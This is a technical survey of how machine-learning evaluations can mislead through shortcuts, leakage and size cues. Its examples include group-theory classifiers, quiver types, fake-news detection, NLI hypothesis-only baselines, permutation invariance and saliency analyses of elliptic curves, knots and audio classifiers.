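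A withheld-family test isn't always harder than a random split. He and Kim's classifier reached only φ = 0.037 on a random split of pairs from other rings, which apparently have 64 elements each. The tables for these rings have 4,096 cells each, compared with at most 100 in the test on unseen rings, so table size may matter more than whether the rings were new.

### Groups drawn as graphs

A Cayley graph represents a group as a network of points instead of a table. Each element is a vertex, and an edge joins g to gs for each s in a chosen set of generators, which are elements whose products give the whole group. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers at each vertex and updates it using the lists at neighbouring vertices.

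In *A General Framework for Learning Algebraic Properties from Cayley Graphs*, Weissblat (2026) trained such networks on a collection of 176 groups. The inputs at each vertex were its number of edges and its distance from the identity. One task was to recognise commutative groups, in which ab = ba for all a and b. The chosen network classified all 40 test groups correctly, including all seven from the PSL(2, q) family, which Weissblat had kept out of training. Each group in this family consists of the two-by-two matrices with determinant 1 over a number system of q elements, with a matrix and its negative counted as one.

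The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 91% to 100% when 40 out of 40 answers are right, and 59% to 100% when seven out of seven are. (When all k answers are right, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/k).) These intervals assume that the test groups were drawn at random, but seven members of one family are not a random sample.

The seven groups are also all non-commutative, so a program that always answers "not commutative" gets them all right. Classifying by size alone would also work, because the PSL(2, q) groups in the test have between 60 and 6,072 elements, while the largest commutative group in Weissblat's published test lists has 37.

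Commutativity is also unusually easy to read from a graph. A group is commutative exactly when its generators commute with each other. If st = ts, then following s and then t from g leads to the same vertex as following t and then s, and the two routes form a loop of four edges. Barket, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) noticed the importance of this loop in *Learning the Graphical Nature of Symmetries*, a study of 131,406 Cayley graphs. They were surprised to find no strong correlation between commutativity and their count of four-step loops, until they realised that they had counted only loops that follow the direction of the edges. The loop for st = ts runs against the direction of two of its edges. If the edges are labelled with their generators and directions, this local pattern is the definition of commutativity, so a network that detects it should succeed on any family.

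The edges in Weissblat's graphs have no directions, however, so other equations can produce the same loop. For example, the group D₁₀ of symmetries of a regular ten-sided figure is not commutative, but with a rotation and a reflection as generators, it has the same graph as the commutative group C₂ × C₁₀ with its usual two generators. Both graphs consist of two rings of ten vertices, with each vertex joined to its partner in the other ring, so the numbers of edges and the distances from the identity are also the same.

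Both groups were in the test set, and the network gave C₂ × C₁₀ a probability of 0.996 of being commutative and D₁₀ a probability of 0.010. A network must give the same answer to identical inputs, so the inputs must have differed in some way that the published description leaves out. Until someone finds the difference, it's unclear whether the network got its perfect score by detecting commutativity or by detecting a trace of how the program built the graphs. The PSL(2, q) graphs came from the same program, so withholding that family from training doesn't show which one the network detected.

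### Solvable groups and size

Weissblat also tested solvability. The commutators of a group, which are the elements aba⁻¹b⁻¹, generate a subgroup. A group is solvable if taking this subgroup, then the subgroup generated by its own commutators, and so on, eventually leaves only the identity. Solvability is less local than commutativity, which can be checked with one equation for each pair of generators.

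An earlier study, *Graph Neural Networks for Predicting Solvability of Finite Groups* (Weissblat, 2026), used 200 groups and withheld the same family. The network got all 46 test groups right, and Weissblat took its success on PSL(2, q) as evidence that it had captured characteristics of solvability rather than simply memorised examples. In the later study, the network got five of the seven right, with a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of 29% to 96%.

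Group size is an obvious possible shortcut, because every group with fewer than 60 elements is solvable. The table compares the networks with a rule that calls every group of 60 or more elements non-solvable. The rule's scores are this report's own calculations from the published lists of test groups.

| Test groups | Network | Size rule |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, all | 46 of 46 | 41 of 46 |
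| Earlier study, PSL(2, q) only | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Later study, all | 37 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Later study, PSL(2, q) only | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

So b is 100% for the withheld family, and the test on it can't detect reliance on size. The later network's probabilities also follow size closely. It gave PSL(2, 5), which has 60 elements, a 0.987 probability of being solvable, and the probability fell at every step as the groups grew, to 0.017 for PSL(2, 23). The network doesn't receive the size as a number, but among groups with similar generators, larger ones tend to have larger distances from the identity.

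The earlier network beat the size rule on the whole test set, so it probably also used something other than size. One of its two least certain answers was for the largest solvable group in the test, with 512 elements, as expected if the network relied on size, but the other was for a group with only 48 elements.

The withheld family was not entirely new either. PSL(2, 5) is the same group as A₅, which the earlier study included in its training or validation data under that name. The same data contained 11 SL(2, q) groups, which become PSL(2, q) groups when a matrix and its negative count as one. The later study had no SL(2, q) groups and did worse on the withheld family. Their absence may be the reason, but the later study also had only 17 non-solvable groups in training, compared with 36 in the earlier one.

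A better family to withhold would contain both solvable and non-solvable groups of the same size. Three of the 47 groups of size 120 are not solvable. If all 47 were left out of training, a rule based only on size could not separate those three from the other 44.

### Larger quivers

A quiver is a directed graph without loops from a vertex to itself or pairs of opposite arrows. Mutation changes a quiver at a chosen vertex j in three steps:

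1. For every path i → j → k, add an arrow i → k.
2. Reverse all the arrows at j.
3. Cancel any pairs of opposite arrows.

For example, mutating the path 1 → 2 → 3 at its middle vertex gives the triangle 1 → 3 → 2 → 1. Two quivers belong to the same class if mutations can turn one into the other. Type A is the class containing a simple path, and type D is the class containing a path with a fork at one end.

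A tutorial in Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, trains a graph network to tell these two types apart. The network trained on 800 quivers with seven or eight vertices and was tested on 100 with nine. It classified 99% of the test quivers correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from about 95% to 100%. A nine-vertex quiver can't be a copy of a smaller one, so splitting by size rules out leakage through copies. Unlike the PSL(2, q) groups, the withheld quivers include both labels.

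In *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2024) had already tested a similar network on much larger increases in size than one extra vertex. They trained it on about 70,000 quivers of six types with up to ten vertices, and tested it on larger ones.

| Vertices | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 99.6% | 97.7% | 94.3% | 91.1% | 89.1% |

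The decline could have a cause other than a shortcut, and He and colleagues attribute it to the network's four layers. Each layer passes information along one arrow, so a vertex can receive information only from vertices up to four arrows away. Much of the definition of type A fits within that range, including the limit of four arrows per vertex and the conditions on how a vertex's arrows form triangles. But the definition also forbids every cycle except triangles of arrows that all point the same way round, while some type D quivers contain one long cycle. Four steps in each direction cover at most nine vertices of a cycle. That is enough for any cycle in the tutorial's test quivers, but not for every cycle in a quiver with 20 vertices.

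If this explanation is right, the errors should be concentrated in quivers with long cycles, and a network with more layers should make fewer of them. If the errors are spread evenly instead, the change of scale could be the cause. The tutorial's network adds up its results over all vertices, so a larger quiver can produce totals outside the range in the training data even if the network recognises every local pattern.

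### Fake news from another source

With text, nobody can write down the true rule, so researchers often train a model on data from one source and test it on a dataset that someone else collected. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) did this without further training between datasets, using XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that covers 100 languages, for fake news in Urdu and English and for sarcasm in English.

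| Training collection | Accuracy on held-out examples from it | Other collection | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | 92.9% | Notri-Fact | 50.1% |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | 95.3% | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3% |
| WELFake (English news) | 98.8% | ISOT | 50.0% |
| ISOT (English news) | 100% | WELFake | 50.1% |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | 78.7% | TweetEval Irony | 64.0% |

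(The table leaves out the transfer from tweets to forum posts, because Haroon describes that run both as a repeated collapse and as one that a technical error prevented.)

Haroon attributes the first row's result to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In Notri-Fact, both kinds average 160 to 170 words, so a network that had learned to call long articles fake would call nearly everything fake. The network labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake. Haroon also reports a macro F₁ score, which averages the F₁ scores of the two classes, of 0.005 for this transfer. That can't be right, since always answering "fake" would score about 0.33. The figure fits the F₁ for real articles alone (own calculation).

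The length explanation is plausible but not established. Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words and retrained the network, and F₁ on held-out articles fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. This doesn't show how much the network relied on length, because much of the length difference between real and fake articles remains. Many real articles are still shorter than 50 words, while long fake ones now have exactly 50.

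Length is an even weaker explanation for the English results. The network received at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article, while articles averaged 1,127 tokens in WELFake and 558 in ISOT, so it probably couldn't detect most of the difference in length. ISOT, the collection that Verma audited, has another shortcut because all its real articles come from Reuters. Learning to recognise Reuters would help little on WELFake, which draws on four sources.

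Switching to another collection changes the topics, publishers, article lengths and labelling methods all at once, so a low score does not show which change caused it. To isolate length, an experimenter could test the network trained on Ax-to-Grind on the Notri-Fact articles cut to 150, 100, 50 and 35 words. If the share of articles labelled "fake" by the network fell steadily as the articles got shorter, and fell equally for real and fake ones, length would be driving the answers. If the share stayed near 99.7%, the cause would more likely be the topics or the style of the sources.

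## Baselines, shuffled labels and symmetry tests

An experimenter can isolate a suspected cause by changing one aspect of a dataset instead of switching to another dataset.

### Training on part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label. If the model scores well, that part contains a cue to the label.

The best-known examples come from natural language inference. The task here is to decide whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 pairs, crowd workers received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs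 in the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MNLI, which draws on more varied texts, the corresponding scores were 53.9% and 35.4%.

The workers' habits had left clues. Workers often contradicted a caption by adding a word such as "no" or "nobody", and wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a reason. For sentences that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal", as the example in their instructions did.

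In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models on ten datasets using only the hypothesis from each sentence pair. On six of the datasets, the model was more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that read both sentences had scored 80.6%.

A successful baseline shows what a network could have done with the dataset, which may differ from what it did. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three networks that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On the hard pairs, the clues in the hypothesis led the classifier to a wrong answer, so the network must have used something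 else as well. The 21-point gap suggests that the clues still influenced the network, but the easy pairs may also be easier for legitimate reasons, since "animal", for example, does follow from "dog".

The gap between the full model and the baseline can also be tiny. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a deliberately difficult dataset, collected in three rounds. A network trained on it scored 43.3% on the second round's test when it read both sentences and 42.6% when it read only the hypothesis. Both scores are about ten points above chance, but reading the other sentence added only 0.7 points, so the higher score is hardly evidence of inference.

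A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline fails, a problem described in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). The cue may lie in the relation between two parts of the input. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the hypotheses that follow from their premise use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the classes were equal in size, a rule that labels every such hypothesis as following from its premise would be right about 96% of the times it applied (own calculation). A model that sees only the hypothesis or only the premise can't apply this rule.

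Latin squares show the same thing exactly. Suppose the positives are group tables of size eight, each with its own random row and column orders, and the negatives are random Latin squares. A single row is then a random arrangement of eight symbols in both classes, so a one-row baseline can't beat chance. A two-row baseline can reach about 90% accuracy with equal classes. It accepts a table if the permutation that takes one row to the other has cycles all of length two or all of length four, which happens for 89% of group tables and 9% of random squares (own calculation). An experimenter who tried only the one-row baseline would have missed this rule.

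### Random labels

To support their results, He and Kim cite a control experiment from an earlier study of Calabi-Yau spaces, the geometric spaces used in string theory. The experimenters labelled each example yes or no at random, and the classifiers' φ fell to about 0. He and Kim conclude that when a classifier recognises a pattern, the pattern has "some inherent meaning". They don't report running the control on group tables.

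A random-label control rules out chance fitting and some programming errors. If a classifier predicted random labels on held-out examples, the program might be scoring it on its training examples by mistake. But the control can't rule out a shortcut, because random labels break the link between the label and every feature. A network that recognised a hospital's mark on X-rays instead of the disease would also drop to φ = 0. Nor does the control detect leakage through copies, because each copy of an object gets its own random label and recognising the object no longer helps.

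A small change makes the control sensitive to leakage: the experimenter assigns the random labels to objects, before making the copies. For example:

1. Draw ten random Latin squares, and label five of them A and five B by lot.
2. Make 100 shuffled copies of each square, and give every copy its square's label.
3. Put 800 of the 1,000 tables into training and 200 into the test set, by chance.

No rule connects the squares to their labels, but a program that stores the canonical form and label of every training table would get all 200 test tables right, since each square has about 80 copies in training. Held-out accuracy above 50%, beyond chance variation, therefore measures leakage. If a classifier recognises a share r of the test tables and guesses the rest, its accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2, so an accuracy of 80% would mean that it recognises 60% of them.

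For comparison, the experimenter can split by object, training on the copies of eight squares and testing on the copies of the other two. The expected accuracy is 50%, even for the program that stores canonical forms. One of the two test squares should be an A and the other a B. If both were A, the training set would contain five Bs and three As, and a classifier that favoured the more common label would score below chance.

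A control for leakage in a real experiment has to use the same classifier and the same way of making copies as that experiment. For He and Kim's experiment, that would mean using the same 40 row orders and 40 column orders for each square.

### Sorting the tables

Aslan, Platt and Sheard (2022), in *Group invariant machine learning by fundamental domain projections*, used a task much like this control. They divided the five groups of one size into two classes, made 20,000 copies per class by shuffling the rows and columns of the groups' tables, and trained classifiers to distinguish the classes. Unless the division follows some property of the groups, a classifier can succeed only by recognising copies of individual groups. A plain neural network reached an accuracy of 0.501, no better than guessing. A linear support vector machine reached 0.994 after a sorting step was applied to the tables.

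The score of 0.501 gives some support to He and Kim's view that machine learning is bad at recognising random permutations. It doesn't show whether their classifier recognised copies, because that classifier combined several other methods and many of its tables shared columns.

The sorting step reorders the columns so that the first row is in ascending order, then reorders the rows so that the first column is. This undoes any shuffle of a group table. Suppose the row that happens to be on top has the heading a. After the columns are in order, the column that shows the symbol k in the top row must have the heading a⁻¹k, because a(a⁻¹k) = k. In that column, a row with heading g has the entry

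g(a⁻¹k) = (ga⁻¹)k = xk, where x = ga⁻¹.

As g runs through the group, x does too, so there is one row of products xk for each x in the group, whichever row was on top. If the symbol 1 stands for the identity, the first entry of row x is x itself, and sorting the rows by their first entries gives the group's one standard table.

So the 40,000 examples become five different tables, each repeated thousands of times, and a random split puts all five in both the training and test sets. The support vector machine only had to separate five points. If the copies also had the growing offset that He and Kim added in some runs, each would be the standard table plus a constant. A linear classifier can ignore that constant by giving the cells weights that add up to zero.

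Aslan and colleagues present 0.994 as an improvement on He and Kim, but the two tasks differ. He and Kim's 49.12% comes from their isomorphism task, in which the classifier has to decide whether two shuffled tables of size twelve belong to the same group. The training pairs came from three groups and the test pairs from the other two, so recognising individual groups can't help there. Aslan and colleagues' task has single tables as inputs. (They introduce the groups as having eight elements but then describe tables of 12 by 12. Both sizes have five groups.)

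Sorting would also solve the isomorphism task, without any training. A program could sort both tables, subtract each table's smallest entry from all its entries, and check whether the results are identical. This works because He and Kim renamed the symbols only by the offset. Their classifier's failure is therefore not evidence that learning methods in general can't solve the task.

Sorting can decide whether a Latin square is a Cayley table. If it is, the result is the same whichever row the program first moves to the top, and the converse also holds. To prove the converse, we can treat each row of the sorted square as a permutation that sends k to the entry in column k. Starting from row s instead replaces each row t with ts⁻¹. If the result never changes, ts⁻¹ is always one of the rows, so the rows form a group under composition and the square is its table. When experimenters sort the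 tables before training, the sorting may therefore do much of the mathematics and leave little for the network to learn.

### Shuffling the Calabi-Yau matrices

Aslan and colleagues also used a dataset of Calabi-Yau spaces to test how much networks depend on the order of rows and columns. Each space is described by a matrix of whole numbers with up to 12 rows and 15 columns, and reordering the rows or columns does not change the space. The networks had to predict a Hodge number, a whole number that describes the shape of the space. (They call it the first Hodge number in the text and the second in the caption of the results.) They trained and tested each network twice, once with the matrices in their published order and once with the rows and columns of every matrix shuffled.

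| Network | Accuracy, published order | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.554 | 0.395 |
| Plain network with preprocessing | 0.858 | 0.417 |
| Inception, a convolutional network | 0.970 | 0.844 |
| Network invariant by design | 0.895 | 0.914 |
| Inception after sorting | 0.969 | 0.539 |
| Inception after ordering against a reference matrix | 0.975 | 0.963 |

The invariant network did about equally well before and after shuffling, so the shuffled matrices still contain the information needed for the prediction. The other networks without an ordering step did worse after shuffling, though Inception's score varied widely between runs (± 0.117). Aslan and colleagues infer that the published order was already systematic.

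That is a reasonable inference, but a systematic order need not be a shortcut. The order might predict the Hodge number directly, for instance if the people who compiled the list arranged different families of spaces differently. Or the order might act like a canonical form, so that the network has fewer variants to learn from the same number of examples. The drop in accuracy is consistent with either explanation.

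Sorting failed here because the matrices contain many zeros, so entries often tie. These two matrices differ only by an exchange of the first two columns:

```
0 0 1        0 0 1
1 2 0        2 1 0
```

Both already have their first row and first column in order, so sorting leaves them different. Group tables don't have this problem because no symbol appears twice in a row or column. The last method in the table avoids most ties. It multiplies each entry of the matrix by the matching entry of a fixed reference matrix, and chooses the order that minimises the sum of these products. The program finds that order by an approximate search.

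All these networks were trained on shuffled matrices before they were tested on shuffled ones, so the results don't show how a network trained on the published order would respond to a shuffled matrix. To find out, an experimenter would keep the trained network fixed and shuffle only the test inputs. The experimenter should report the share of changed answers as well as the accuracy, because a network that isn't invariant can score the same on both versions. Suppose a two-class network scores 95% on both the original and the shuffled inputs. If its mistakes on the two versions were independent, it would change its answer on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the objects, whereas an invariant network would never change its answer.

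### Invariance by construction

Some networks are invariant before any training. Consider a layer that receives numbers x₁, …, xₙ and replaces each one with

a·xᵢ + b·(x₁ + … + xₙ),

using the same two weights a and b for every i. Exchanging two inputs exchanges the two corresponding outputs and changes nothing else. If the network adds up all the outputs at the end, the order of the inputs can't affect its answer. An ordinary layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights and no such guarantee.

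The graph network for quivers in Yidi Qi's tutorial, part of the collection by Howard and colleagues, works on the same principle, since each vertex adds up what it receives from its neighbours. Renumbering the vertices of a test quiver changed the output by exactly 0.0, and this invariance doesn't depend on training.

Guaranteeing invariance can remove information the network needs. For tables, a natural invariant design updates each cell from its own value, the sum of its row, the sum of its column and the sum of the whole table. This design can't distinguish between Latin squares of the same size. Every row and column contains the same symbols, so all the row and column sums are equal, and after one layer the value in a cell depends only on the cell's symbol. The same is true after every later layer. The final total is therefore identical for all Latin squares of that size, and the network's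 φ is 0 despite its invariance (own derivation).

Augmentation gives no comparable guarantee, especially if it uses only some of the permutations. If an experimenter shuffles the rows of every training table but never the columns, training does not teach the network to give the same output when the columns are shuffled.

Mallory, Huang and Austern (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence*, studied a milder omission. They simulated 200 examples of 500 numbers each, divided into groups within which the numbers were statistically interchangeable. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier with one weight per number. Augmenting the data by shuffling all the numbers within each group reduced the test error substantially, and adding more shuffled copies reduced it further. When they shuffled only the first 80% of each group,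 the test error was within the error margins of the result without augmentation.

The number of free weights may explain this (own explanation). With enough fully shuffled copies, the regression must give every number in a group the same weight, so each group has only one free weight. Shuffling only 80% of the numbers leaves the other 100 with their own weights, which is enough to overfit 200 examples. The model also isn't invariant, because swapping a number from the shuffled part with one from the rest can change its answer. The experiment measured only test error, and only for a linear model, so partial shuffling might hurt a deep network less.

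Augmentation can cover every permutation when there are only a few. Aslan and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90°. Its accuracy was 94.1% without augmentation, 94.8% with 50% more examples, and 96.1% with all four rotations of every digit. The rows and columns of a 12 × 12 table can be ordered in about 2 × 10¹⁷ ways, which is far too many for augmentation to cover.

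### Editing out one feature

Shuffling a group table removes any cue in its order and is certain to preserve the label, while a near-miss exchange is certain to change the label. Text has no such reliable transformations. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to make the edits instead:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that checks whether an example has the pattern.
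2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A second model rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The short program checks that the pattern is gone, and a third model checks the label.
4. The classifier under test reads both versions. It counts as exploiting the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

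On MNLI, this procedure reduced 625 candidates to ten patterns. It confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related network with more extensive pretraining. The largest effects came from word overlap between the two sentences. Removing the overlap lowered BERT's probability that the hypothesis follows by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the pattern defined overlap. A hypothesis-only baseline could not have found these overlap patterns. Removing negations from the hypothesis lowered the probability of a contradiction by 8 points.

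In a check of 100 edited examples, only 94 had kept their correct label. If BERT's probability fell from 100% to zero on the other six, they alone would lower the average by six points. The overlap effects are well above that, but three of the confirmed effects are only 6.7 to 7.9 points. Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that an edit often removes several overlapping patterns, so the measured fall is an upper limit on each pattern's effect.

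The one pattern that neither network was found to exploit was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest association with a label, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a network doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in a dataset. It is a weak example, because the average fall was 7.4 points, more than for two of the confirmed patterns. The pattern also occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples. BERT exploited three patterns that RoBERTa did not, which is better evidence for the claim.

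As a control, they applied the procedure to film reviews, where words such as "terrible" are part of what makes a review negative. As they had expected, it confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, and the average change was below one point. But an edit that has to keep a review negative will probably replace "terrible" with another negative word, so a network that had only memorised a long list of negative words would pass this test too.

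Retraining also gave evidence about word overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT together with a simple model that saw only the confirmed patterns, and reweighted the examples so that those patterns helped BERT less during training. BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test set built to defeat word-overlap rules, rose from about 52% to 65%, while its accuracy on MNLI changed by no more than 1.2 points.

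## What attribution analysis can show

Attribution analysis starts from the trained network and assigns each part of an input a score for its contribution to the network's output. The experimenter then looks at which parts score highest. Unlike editing a feature out of the inputs, this doesn't require a person or a language model to propose the feature first.

### Gradient saliency

The simplest attribution method is saliency, the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ of the network's score S for a class with respect to each input value xᵢ. It measures how fast the score changes when that value changes slightly. If the score is 3x₁ − x₂, the saliency is (3, −1) for every input. For most networks it varies from input to input, as it does for

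S(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂².

At the input (1, 3) the saliency is (2, 6), and at (1, −3) it is (2, −6).

To describe a network rather than a single answer, experimenters average. The class-averaged saliency is

Wᵢ = (1/N) Σ ∂S/∂xᵢ,

where S is the score for one class and the sum runs over the N examples that the network assigns to that class. If (1, 3) and (1, −3) are the only two, the average is (2, 0). That suggests that x₂ doesn't matter, although it contributes 9 of the 11 points in both scores. Averaging the absolute values gives (2, 6), which avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect.

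Occlusion replaces one input value with a neutral one and records how much the score falls. Integrated gradients adds up the derivatives on the way from a neutral input x̄ to the actual input x:

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

The results sum to the difference between the two scores. With zero as the neutral value, both methods give (2, 9) at the input (1, 3). The methods differ when the inputs interact. If S = x₁x₂, occluding either value at (1, 1) lowers the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each value 1, while integrated gradients gives each ½.

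### Elliptic curves and small primes

Yidi Qi's tutorial in the collection by Howard and colleagues applies class-averaged saliency to elliptic curves. These are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b with rational coefficients. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational solutions. A curve of rank 1 has infinitely many, and a standard way of combining solutions produces them all from a single one together with a finite set of others. The network had to tell the two ranks apart from 1,229 numbers per curve, one for each prime p below 10,000. Each number compares the count of solutions modulo p with the typical count:

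ã_p = (p + 1 − number of solutions) / (2√p),

where the count includes one extra point at infinity.

The dataset contained 17,340 curves with a conductor of at most 3,000. The conductor is a whole number that records the primes at which a curve degenerates. A convolutional network trained on 13,872 of the curves classified 99.88% of the other 3,468 correctly.

Qi computed the saliency at several stages of training. After one pass through the data, it was noise. After four passes it was smooth, with waves below about p = 4,000, and after seven it was concentrated on the small primes. Mathematicians already knew that the small primes carry a signal. When they average the values for all curves of one rank, the averages rise and fall in waves called murmurations, and in this dataset the two ranks differ most at small p.

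The network gives most weight to a region where a known signal is strongest, but the tutorial cautions that this is different from discovering murmurations independently. Two other features of the saliency provide even less evidence about the mathematics. As Qi notes, its smoothness comes from the architecture, because a convolutional network uses the same weights all along the sequence of primes. The saliency also has opposite signs for the two ranks, which the tutorial calls the correct signature for this kind of task. But the usual training loss pushes the two outputs of any two-class network in opposite directions, so a network that had learned a shortcut would probably show the same pattern.

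Behaviour provides some evidence too. A small Transformer that received inputs for only the first 100 primes, up to 541, reached 99.51%, so the small primes are enough for the task. This doesn't show that the convolutional network ignored the large ones. To check, an experimenter could replace that network's inputs for large primes with those of a randomly chosen curve and count how many answers change.

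### Curves with identical inputs

The elliptic-curve data may also contain leakage. Two curves are isogenous if a certain kind of map connects them. Isogenous curves have the same conductor, the same rank and the same number of solutions modulo every prime at which they don't degenerate, so the network receives identical inputs with the same label. The three curves of conductor 11, for example, are all isogenous.

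The tutorial describes a split by curve. If the split was random, a held-out curve with one isogenous partner in the dataset would have that partner in training 80% of the time, and a curve with two partners would have at least one in training 96% of the time. Qi removed duplicates from the quiver data, but the tutorial mentions no such step for the curves. It also doesn't give the number of isogeny classes, which would show how many of the 17,340 inputs are distinct.

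The published scores limit how much the leak could matter (own calculation). A plain network of about the same size got every training curve right, so it must also have been right on every held-out curve that was an exact copy of one. Its 30 mistakes on the 3,468 held-out curves were therefore all on curves without a copy in training. If half the held-out curves had copies, its accuracy on the rest would be 98.3% instead of 99.1%. The convolutional network made only four mistakes, so its accuracy on the rest would be at least 99.8%. Even if 90% of the held-out curves had copies, these figures would be 91% and 99%. Keeping each isogeny class on one side of the split would let the experimenter measure accuracy on curves that are new to the network, and recompute the saliency on them.

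### From saliency to a theorem about knots

The best-known case in which saliency led to new mathematics concerns knots, which are closed loops in space. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between a knot's signature σ, a whole number from algebra, and a set of measurements of the curved geometry of the space around the knot. A network with three hidden layers predicted the signature from these measurements with 78% accuracy on held-out knots, compared with a baseline of 25%.

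They then averaged the absolute derivative of the training loss with respect to each measurement. Three measurements had the largest averages: the real part of the complex meridional translation μ, the imaginary part of μ, and the longitudinal translation λ. A new network that received only these three was as accurate as the first. The mathematicians combined them into one quantity, the natural slope Re(λ/μ), and a linear model using the slope alone also reached 78% accuracy.

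This suggested a conjecture, that |2σ − slope| is always less than c₁ · volume + c₂ for some constants c₁ and c₂. Several large datasets from different sources supported it. It was false nonetheless, and the mathematicians found counterexamples by constructing knots from braids of a special form. They repaired the statement with another of the more salient measurements, the injectivity radius, which describes how narrow the space around the knot becomes. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved that

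|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³

for some constant c. The theorem rests on the proof and not on the network, so it would hold even if the saliency had been misleading.

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that the network's part was small. He divides the work into eleven steps and finds that two of them used machine learning. Together, those two steps established only that three measurements largely predict the signature. He thinks conventional statistics would probably have done as well, because there were millions of examples and about a dozen inputs, three of them relevant. That seems right, but it criticizes the credit given to deep learning more than the inference. The inference was sound because the researchers retrained on the three measurements alone, which tested the hypothesis they had drawn from the saliency analysis.

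Later studies also found the three measurements most important, but not always in the same order. *KAN* (2024) used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, and reached 81.6% accuracy. It ranked the real part of μ first, whereas Davies and colleagues had found the imaginary part most important. *CVKAN* (2025), which treats μ as one complex number, again found μ and λ the most relevant.

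The formula for the slope offers one possible reason for the disagreement (own calculation). With μ = a + bi and λ real, the slope is λa/(a² + b²), and its derivatives are

- λ(b² − a²)/(a² + b²)² with respect to a,
- −2λab/(a² + b²)² with respect to b.

Of the two parts of μ, the slope is sensitive only to b where a = b, and only to a where a = 0. Which part ranks first can therefore depend on the knots in the dataset, although calculating the slope always requires both.

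### Watermarks and laughter

Attribution has also exposed shortcuts. In PASCAL VOC, a competition in recognising objects in photographs, the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used attribution to show that a winning classifier relied on the watermark. They named such classifiers after Clever Hans, a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that a single test image can be enough to reveal this kind of fault. This shortcut was easier to recognise because the watermark is small, visible and plainly not part of a horse. A map that highlighted the animal's legs would have been much harder to interpret.

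Sounds are harder to inspect than photographs, so Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, turned attributions into words. They trained classifiers to recognise five sounds. In one version of the data, the clips of the target sound also contained a second sound, such as laughter during applause, and no other class did. Their procedure was as follows:

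1. Silence parts of a clip, in pieces of a tenth of a second, and record how the classifier's output changes.
2. Keep the most important 10% of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Have a language model extract recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 clips, and keep those that at least three of the six audio models support.

To check whether a classifier had learned the shortcut, they also tested it on target clips without the second sound. Each score is the average of the classifier's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips.

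| Target and second sound | Score with second sound | Score without it | Concept found for the second sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | none |

The other clips were the same in both tests, so the whole fall comes from the target clips. For liquids, the share recognised fell by about 54 percentage points (own calculation). The procedure clearly identified three of the four shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only vaguely.

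The exception was the pairing of dogs with clocks. The clock sound was as closely tied to the label as the second sound in the other pairs, but removing it made no significant difference (p = 0.433), and no concept related to clocks appeared. The procedure evidently doesn't pick out every sound that accompanies a class. However, one pair is limited evidence, and audio models may fail to detect a ticking clock in short fragments.

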